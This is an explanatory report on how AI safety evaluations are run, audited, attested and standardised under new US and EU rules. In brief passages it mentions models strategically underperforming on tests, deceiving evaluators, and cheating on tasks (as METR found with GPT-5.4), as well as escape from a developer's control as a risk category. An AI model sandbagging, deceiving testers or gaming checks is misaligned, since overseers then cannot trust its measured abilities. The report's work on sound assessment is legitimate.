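# Certified self-assessment and independent audit of AI safety evaluations

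## What a safety evaluation claims and who can vouch for it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do things that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting outside its operators' control. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests on their own products and publish their conclusions, which outsiders can seldom check. Two remedies used in older industries are now under discussion. In certified self-assessment, the developer still does the testing, but a named person signs for the result and is held responsible if it turns out to be false. In an independent audit, an outside body examines the evidence and gives its own opinion.

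The subject moved from specialist papers into legislatures during 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and that in many industries such oversight began only after a major disaster.

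### From a test to a published conclusion

In most evaluations of ability, evaluators give the model a set of tasks, record its answers or actions, and have a person or a program mark each attempt. The model's score is the share of tasks it solves. In evaluations of behaviour, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could, for instance, deceive its operator, and count how often it does.

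*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sets out a definition of catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois now share almost word for word. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime such as a cyberattack that the model commits without supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Evaluators cannot stage such an incident as a test, so they measure something smaller and safer, and someone then has to infer the catastrophic risk from the results.

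A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which evaluation results trigger which safeguards. Without such rules, nobody has to act on a score. A threshold is a result at which the framework requires a stated action, such as tightening security around the model's weights (the files that hold what it learned in training) or delaying its release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists what a framework would have to cover under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress: thresholds for catastrophic risk and the method of assessing it, the security of the weights, the response to incidents, and decisions about both releasing a model and using it inside the company. Internal use belongs on the list because a developer can run a dangerous model for its own purposes without ever selling it.

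Developers publish evaluation results in a few kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report covers more ground. In it, the developer argues from test results, safeguards and company practice to a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. Statutes tend to use the term "transparency report". According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York's new law requires the largest developers to publish one before they release a new or substantially modified model. It must include the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of the risk evaluations. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

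System cards leave out much of what the test logs record. Brundage and colleagues complain that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, enough detail to judge whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or any way to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of these omissions are defensible. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a bioweapon, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Publishing everything is therefore not a complete answer, and the case for outside assessment rests largely on the need for someone other than the developer to see the unpublished material and report on it to everyone else.

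### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards once a model solves 75 of 150 hazardous tasks (50 per cent). The newest model solves 63 (42 per cent), which is 12 short of the threshold, so the developer reports that the model has not crossed it.

The developer's sentence contains four claims, though it sounds like a single fact. A reader who wants to rely on it has to accept all four.

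**The score is accurate.** The model solved 63 tasks under the conditions the developer describes. The claim fails if the marking program rejected correct answers, if a software fault made some tasks impossible, or if the team ran the test several times and reported the run it liked best. Twelve correct answers marked as failures would be enough to change the conclusion. This is probably the easiest of the four claims to check, since anyone with the tasks, the logs and some computing time can mark the answers again.

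**The test measures the danger.** This claim is about construct validity, which is whether a test captures what it is supposed to stand for. Say the 150 tasks are separate steps in a cyberattack. A model that fails more than half of them could still seriously help a criminal who can do those steps himself, and one that solves every step separately might be unable to combine them. The 50 per cent threshold is also open to doubt, because it is the developer's judgement about where the danger begins, and the danger may begin at 30. Settling these questions takes people who know how real attacks happen, rather than a second marking of the answers, and those people may well disagree.

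**The developer fully elicited the model.** Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, software tools, more computing time or further training. Let *s* be the share of tasks the model solved in the test, and *s\** the largest share that a capable and determined user could get it to solve. Marking errors aside, *s* cannot exceed *s\**, so the measured 42 per cent establishes that *s\** is at least 42 per cent. The safety question is whether *s\** is below 50 per cent. To conclude that it is, the developer must also show that more effort would have added less than eight percentage points. The score cannot show this, so the evidence has to come from a record of what the testers tried and how much each attempt helped.

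A developer could avoid the difficulty by defining the threshold as a score under one fixed set-up. A score of 42 would then be below a threshold of 50, even if better elicitation could raise it. But it would be less clear that the test measures the danger, because a criminal will not keep to that set-up. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may become more likely to strategically perform below their ability.

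**The developer followed its framework.** A framework usually sets more than a numerical threshold. It may specify which version of the model to test, how long before release to test it, who reviews the result and what kind of change calls for a new test. If the team tested a version from six weeks before release and the company then trained the model further, the developer may have broken its own rules even if the score of 42 per cent is accurate. Checking this claim requires dated records, minutes and interviews with staff, because running the model again would not show whether the developer followed the rules.

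Any of the four can fail while the other three hold, so a demand for "an AI audit" is ambiguous unless it specifies what the audit should check. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association has an interest in slowing state legislation, and it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law that year, but he is right that these definitions are needed. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework without showing that 50 per cent was a sensible threshold.

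### Who does the checking

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, often for the same thing. Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that distinguish most of these terms, though certification needs two definitions. An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A verification confirms whether one specific claim is true. "Assessment" covers either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them.

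| Term | What happens | Example outside AI | In the case of the 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone measures a property | A laboratory crashes a car and measures the force on the dummy | A team runs the tasks and gets 42 per cent |
| Verification | Someone checks one stated claim | An inspector measures whether a petrol pump delivers the litre it displays | An assessor marks the answers again and confirms 63 successes |
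| Audit | A qualified party works through records, systems and claims and gives an opinion | An accounting firm examines a company's books | An auditor compares logs, minutes and interviews with the framework |
| Personal certification | A named individual signs that an assessment is true and complete, and answers for it | A chief executive signs off a listed company's annual report under US securities law | An executive signs the statement that the model has not crossed the threshold |
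| Third-party certification | An outside body issues a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard | A testing company approves a toaster to carry its safety mark | An outside body certifies that the developer's testing process meets a published standard |

The two kinds of certification have little in common except the name. An executive's signature adds no evidence to the 150 tasks and 63 successes, but the executive now has something to lose by signing and may ask harder questions first. An outside body's certificate adds a new judgement, but only about whether the product or organisation meets the standard, so it doesn't cover elicitation unless the standard does.

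Who does the evaluation also matters. A first-party assessment is one an organisation makes of itself, such as a restaurant's log of its own fridge temperatures. A third-party assessment comes from someone outside the transaction, such as a health inspector who measures the temperatures herself. (The second party is the customer.) AI developers run first-party tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also tested models before release, as third parties. According to Brundage and colleagues, these bodies found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

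The developer knows how it ran the test but has a commercial reason to prefer one answer. An outsider may have no such reason, but often has too little access to judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers do let outsiders see non-public material, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor may publish. Calling an assessor "third-party" therefore doesn't establish that it had enough access or independence to vouch for a result. In the case of the invented developer, an outsider who sees only the system card can do little more than repeat the figure of 42 per cent. One who has the tasks and the logs can vouch for the score. To vouch for elicitation, the outsider needs time with the model itself and the skill to push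 it harder than the developer did.

### The laws in play

Several American laws now build on these ideas. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing of California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on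 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

California added two more laws on 9 September 2026. According to State Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which are outside assessors that meet state requirements. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

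The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill, introduced on 23 July 2026. Trahan, one of its two lead authors, released a summary of a reworked version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

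The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with those duties.

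## Making an evaluation reproducible

The accuracy of the score looked easiest to check of the four claims in the developer's sentence, because someone can run the 150 tasks again. But people use "reproducible" to mean any of three things. A test is repeatable if the same team runs it again under the same conditions and gets the same number. A conclusion is replicable if another team, with its own software and perhaps its own tasks, also finds that the model is below the threshold. A test has construct validity if it measures the right danger, which re-running it cannot establish.

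Suppose the 150 tasks are written questions about how to carry out a cyberattack. The developer runs them twice, and the model scores 42 per cent both times. An outside team writes 150 new questions in the same style, runs them with its own software and gets 44 per cent. The developer's result is therefore repeatable, and the outside team has replicated its conclusion. But a real attacker would give the model a terminal and let it try a command, read the error and try again, and a model that fails most of the written questions might do well at that. If so, both teams have measured the wrong thing, and their agreement makes the mistake harder to notice.

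Even getting the same score twice from a language model is difficult. The software usually picks each word partly at random. The arithmetic also varies because a chip rounds as it adds, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with how many requests the chip is handling at once. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a single changed choice alters everything the model writes after it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested one compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on three hardware set-ups, using 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, and they attributed the differences to random sampling. An outside team therefore shouldn't expect to get exactly the original score. It needs to know how much the scores from two honest runs can differ, and what else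 might have differed between the runs.

### What to fix and record

Two published lists cover most of what a second team would need to reproduce an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests (the next section covers such reporting standards). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what outside evaluators should report. The checklist below combines both lists and adds full logs.

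| Item | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on |
| Tasks and prompts | The text of every task, with all instructions and worked examples the model received |
| Tools and scaffold | The software around the model: its tools, memory, retry rules and internet access |
| Budget | Limits on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, time and money |
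| Attempts | Tries per task, number of complete runs, and the rule for combining them |
| Grader | The marking rules, who or what applied them, and how often two graders agree |
| Exclusions | Every task or attempt the team left out, and why |
| Logs | Every input, output, tool call and mark, with the time |

Any of these can change a score by more than the eight points that separate the invented developer from its threshold. Several of them changed the score in the Llama experiment. When Schnabl and colleagues ran the model again at higher numerical precision, with room for longer inputs, it scored 58.9 per cent. The published figure, from a test that gave the model five worked examples before each question, was 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1's score on MMLU therefore ranged from 48.6 to 66.7 per cent, depending on the set-up. When the team left out answers that the marking software could not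 read, the run that had scored 51.4 per cent rose to 57.4.

Safeguards can hide a model's ability, because a grader normally records a refusal as a failure even though the model may be able to do the task. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers report results only for models with their safeguards on, which understates how dangerous the models would be if someone got around the safeguards. If 12 of the invented model's 87 failures were refusals, a user who could get around the refusals might bring its score to the threshold.

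The scaffold, the software around the model, matters most in long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the scaffold condensed earlier work and carried the important parts forward. OpenAI has some interest in showing that scaffolds matter, because it wants outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding product. But the effect is plausible for any model that needs information from a hundred steps earlier.

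An evaluation's result can also depend on its token budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget, according to OpenAI. A tight limit can also change what a test measures. Solberg tested versions of the Qwen3 models on school mathematics and found that they sometimes wrote long, step-by-step solutions that ran past 256 tokens before reaching an answer. With a limit of 256, the score would mostly have measured how often each version switched to this style, so he raised the limit to 1,024.

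A model that solves a task one time in five has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. Testers should decide whether to count the average try or the best one based on the threat, since an attacker who can check whether an exploit worked needs only one success. OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that usually fails may still be cheap enough to be useful.

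Just 12 grading mistakes could have hidden a crossing in the running case. Graders also have to decide what counts as solving a task. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, roughly halved one estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities by disqualifying successes in which the model had cheated. Excluding tasks can also change the result, even if every task is marked correctly. If the team discards 24 of the failed tasks as broken, the model has solved 63 of 126, which is exactly 50 per cent. The team may be right that the tasks were broken, but other teams need the logs to check.

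### How far 42 is from 50

The developer chose its 150 tasks from a much larger number it could have written. If the score is meant to describe the model's ability at hazardous tasks of this kind, luck in the choice of tasks is a source of error. Let *p* be the share solved and *n* the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard error, which is the typical size of that luck, is

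√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.42 × 0.58/150) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 34.1 to 49.9 per cent. If the developer drew many sets of tasks and calculated an interval for each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The threshold of 50 per cent is a tenth of a point above the interval.

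Test tasks are rarely independent, though. Writers tend to produce them in batches, such as five tasks about the same software, and one error about how the software works may cause a model to fail all five. The intra-group correlation, written *ρ*, measures how similar results are within a group. At *ρ* = 0 the tasks are unrelated, and at *ρ* = 1 the model always passes or fails a whole group together, so each group provides no more information than one task would. For groups of size *m*, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

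The standard error rises to 6.0 points and the interval becomes 30.3 to 53.7, which includes the threshold. The 150 tasks now provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. A one-sided calculation suits the safety question better, since only a high true rate would be dangerous, but its upper limit of 51.8 is still above the threshold, so it doesn't support the claim either.

The developer may then say that the model solved 63 of 150 tasks under the stated conditions, and that the best estimate of its success rate is below the threshold. It cannot say that the test has shown the model to be below the threshold, because the results are compatible with a true rate of 50 per cent or slightly more. With these groups, the upper end of the interval would have been under 50 per cent only if the model had solved 57 tasks or fewer. Alternatively, the developer could write more tasks. A score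 of 42 per cent would be enough with about 325 tasks in total, provided that the extra tasks formed new groups of five instead of enlarging the old ones.

The developer is on firmer ground if its framework defines the threshold as a score on these particular 150 tasks. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, leaving only the variation between runs, which can be small. Suppose the model always solves 50 of the tasks, always fails 74 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 26. It will average 63 successes, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 tasks, and will almost never reach 75. "Not crossed" would be a fair report of the model's performance on those 150 tasks, but would be little evidence about other attacks. A framework can specify in advance whether the threshold applies only to these tasks or to attacks more generally, and whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval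 has to stay below 50%.

Neither interval accounts for weak elicitation. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, as in the UK institute's test, both intervals surround a score that is too low.

### Tests that have to stay secret

Publishing everything in the checklist is the simplest way to make a test reproducible, but it is unsafe for tasks on hazardous subjects such as bioweapons, and it can also spoil the test. Once the tasks are online, their answers can end up in a later model's training data, and the model may then recite them without having the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where they can.

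Developers usually won't hand over a model's weights, and outside testers may not want developers to see their test tasks, especially if the tasks contain classified material. At a May 2026 meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described auditing tools that don't require either side to show the other its secrets (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*).

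McCaslin and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement. The developer leaves the hazardous details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers still can't repeat the test, but they learn that an independent body with the full details has examined it. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed public report may not allow replication, because developers often test private versions of models with private software.

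Held-out tests address the problem of test tasks leaking into training. The test's owner publishes a few tasks to show outsiders what kind they are, and keeps the rest from everyone who trains models. In the running case, the owner might publish 30 tasks and hold back 120. If a later model solves 80 per cent of the published tasks and 45 per cent of the others, the owner has reason to suspect leakage. Using the held-out tasks can expose them, however. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, every held-out task passes through them, and the developer could keep a copy. The owner can write replacements, but then this year's score is no longer quite comparable with last year's.

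Sealing the logs makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. Before the test, the developer calculates hashes of the model file, the tasks, the marking code and the analysis plan, and lodges them with a regulator or in a public register. Afterwards it adds the hash of the logs. An assessor who receives the files a year later can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody has altered the files. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a developer could use the hash of a private test to show progress from one model to the next without publishing the test. But sealing doesn't show that the logs were accurate to begin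 with, and a developer can still report selectively by running the test ten times and sealing only one set of logs.

A trusted re-run can catch a false log. Suppose the model really solved 75 of 150 tasks, and the developer changed 12 of the successes to failures to report only 63. An assessor who re-runs 30 tasks chosen at random has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of the altered 12. Recognising the alteration is harder, because a model that solved a task on one run might fail it on the next.

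An assessor can check an evaluation run by recomputing the model's internal values on the same text, rather than testing whether the model succeeds again. *TOPLOC* describes a method in which the operator stores a compact fingerprint of these values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An assessor with access to the model then recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Because the assessor needs access to the weights, the re-run for a closed model has to take place somewhere the developer trusts.

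### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or change. Schnabl and colleagues used one to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the tests to the developer.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the data. The secure environment starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, and the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor check this signature before the developer sends its model and the auditor sends its tests, both encrypted so that only the secure environment can open them. The environment runs the tests in isolation and issues a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the data to a single result. The statement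 goes into a public log.

If the hardware works as advertised, the statement proves that this code, run on this model with this data, produced this score, which rules out a made-up score or a swapped model. The same method can later show users that they are using the model that was tested. This second use could be more valuable to auditors because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a change to the system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days.

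The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud because the secure environment did not support graphics chips, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. At the prototype's speed, an attempt requiring 10 million tokens of output would take about two months. Schnabl and colleagues say it cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but the prices they list are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the secure environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip, a 48-fold difference. The lower multiple matches their run on an ordinary processor without the secure environment. They expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times.

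Speed is probably the easier problem. Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware vendor, and researchers have published several attacks on products of this type. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that these products offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, which is a problem when the machine is in the data centre of the company under test. The paper also reports that current versions are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. The prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit.

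### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that such a proof lets one party certify that a result came from the claimed computation without revealing the data or the model's parameters. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. Its software then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the developer knows values satisfying all of them. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, anyone can check a typical proof in milliseconds to seconds, and nearly all the computation goes into producing it.

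These proofs have quickly become faster to produce. South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration for evaluations in 2024, and needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Two years later, Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. At that rate, proving 10 million tokens costs roughly $160, so money is no longer the main obstacle for an open model of this size.

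Solberg, whose company built the system, acknowledges other obstacles. The proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model to an integer version, which makes it somewhat less capable. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. If the invented developer's 42 per cent came from an integer version, the original might do a little better, and the proof would not cover the original. About 19,000 proofs would also reveal the model's weights, so a company that wants to keep its model secret cannot use the system.

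FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. It proves windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token. By Solberg's account, it also accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score and could then get one by cutting answers short.

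Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the operator commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on the same model. This is closer to a spot check, because a checker who looks at one path may miss a change elsewhere.

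South and colleagues observe that such an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A secure environment or a proof will certify a test even if its tasks are poor, its budget is too small or its scaffold holds the model back. Proofs are also hard to apply to tests that involve anything besides the model. For programming tasks, South and colleagues note, a proof that kept the model's code private would have to show both that the model wrote the code and that the code ran correctly. If the 150 tasks are attacks on a simulated network, a proof can establish that the model wrote each command, but someone else would still have to vouch for the network's replies and for the grader that marked 87 of the attempts as failures.

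## Making evaluations uniform across developers

Two developers' scores can be reproducible and still be useless for comparing their models if the tests were different. Suppose the first developer reports that its model solved 42 per cent of a set of hazardous tasks, and a second developer reports 35 per cent. The lower score may not mean that the second model is safer, because the developers may have used different tasks, counted different numbers of attempts, or tested with different safeguards switched on.

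A regulator could deal with this in three ways. It could make both developers run the same test, with the same 150 tasks and the same marking. Outsiders could then compare the scores, provided that the set-ups also matched. It could instead let each developer write its own tasks but set common rules on elicitation, attempts and marking. Outsiders could then compare how hard each developer looked for danger, but the scores of 35 and 42 would still be on different scales. Or it could let developers test as they liked but require them to report the same facts in the same form, so that outsiders could see where the two tests differed and judge whether the comparison was fair.

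None of these would make the thresholds uniform. If both developers ran the same test and the second had set its threshold at 30 per cent, its model would need extra safeguards with a score of 35 per cent, while the first developer's model would not need them with a score of 42 per cent.

Running the same test also lets a developer compare a new model with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes such relative assessments in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already assessed, the developer infers that it poses less risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look acceptable beside the last one while the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025)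 lets developers skip parts of the full assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Code limits the problem by requiring that the reference model either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.

### A common form of report

STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to standardize evaluation reports. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

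| Group | Criteria | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns, the scores that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample task with its answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of tasks, who wrote the marking rules, who or what applied them, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability |
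| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, expected progress, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

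Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. A report earns 1 point if it includes the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the invented developer tests its model on biology tasks and reports only that the model solved 63 of 150 and so has not crossed the threshold. This report earns a full point for the number of tasks, nothing for elicitation, and half a point for the score, because the developer hasn't explained why it chose that statistic. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

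The criteria on interpretation differ most from current practice. For full credit, a developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. The hypothetical developer could have told a government institute before the test that it would treat the threshold as crossed if the upper end of the confidence interval reached 50 per cent. It would then have to admit any switch to the more convenient best estimate after seeing the results.

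STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. The current version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. It leaves out expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, and human uplift trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an uplift trial from March 2026 in which researchers compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had only internet search.

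Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the exercise measured ordinary practice rather than compliance with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report came close to that combined total for any single test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.

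None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They contained no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would have overturned their conclusions. The missing sample questions are hard to excuse as a safety precaution, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) had recommended in March of that year that developers publish one example question with the hazardous details removed. Each of the three companies, or its parent, had helped to found the Forum.

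Scores on the same test can mislead when developers use different versions of it. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59 per cent, so o3 appeared to be no more capable. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, where the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. The easier version was probably too easy to distinguish between good models, although its questions were also slightly different. A rival that scored 50 per cent on the harder version would have looked weaker than o3 with its 59 per cent on the easier one, despite outscoring o3 on the harder version.

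Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart, which had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's other models. Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three tests and roughly match them on three more. But Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

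Their grades also involve judgement. All three graders helped write STREAM, and they settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote, but they sent their assessments to the companies before finalising them. I expect the omissions to be more reliable than the exact counts, since it is fairly easy to see whether a report contains a sample question.

### Common methods

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice prescribes methods, but it applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that a developer who adheres to the Code complies with the AI Act, which is a strong incentive to sign.

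Signatories' tests must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. A developer might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs and an inspection of what the model did. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

The Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk that they bring out too little of a model's ability or that the model deceives them. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario and the way people are likely to use the model, including its tools and scaffold. In the invented case, a score of 42 per cent from a bare model would not be enough if the company planned to sell it with a terminal and web access.

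The Code also states that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must usually engage outside evaluators, who are entitled to similar resources.

Under these rules, one signatory could model a lone student and another a well-funded team, and both could follow the Code with very different tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that comparisons between systems would mean more if evaluators specified whom they were modelling. The Code already does this for security, where its glossary describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar description of the misuser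 in each risk scenario would make it much easier to tell whether two developers had tested their models equally hard. The public may still not see enough to make that comparison, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers' published accounts with the Code's elicitation rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the Institute recorded "Not Mentioned". Some of these five may have used such techniques without describing them, but outsiders cannot tell.

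Even the three more open companies counted attempts differently. In cyber tests, OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts, while Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50. If a model solves a task on one attempt in 20, and the task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of success is 46 per cent with 12 attempts (1 − 0.95^12) and 92 per cent with 50. On tasks like this, the same model could score twice as high under one company's rules as under the other's. OpenAI's system card also listed custom training, scaffolding and prompting without specifying which tests used them.

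The gap between the companies had not closed by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, kept elicitation as one of six indicators of risk assessment and added the French developer Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. These grades are only a rough guide to elicitation, because they also cover outside testing and bug bounties, and the seven reviewers used their own weights.

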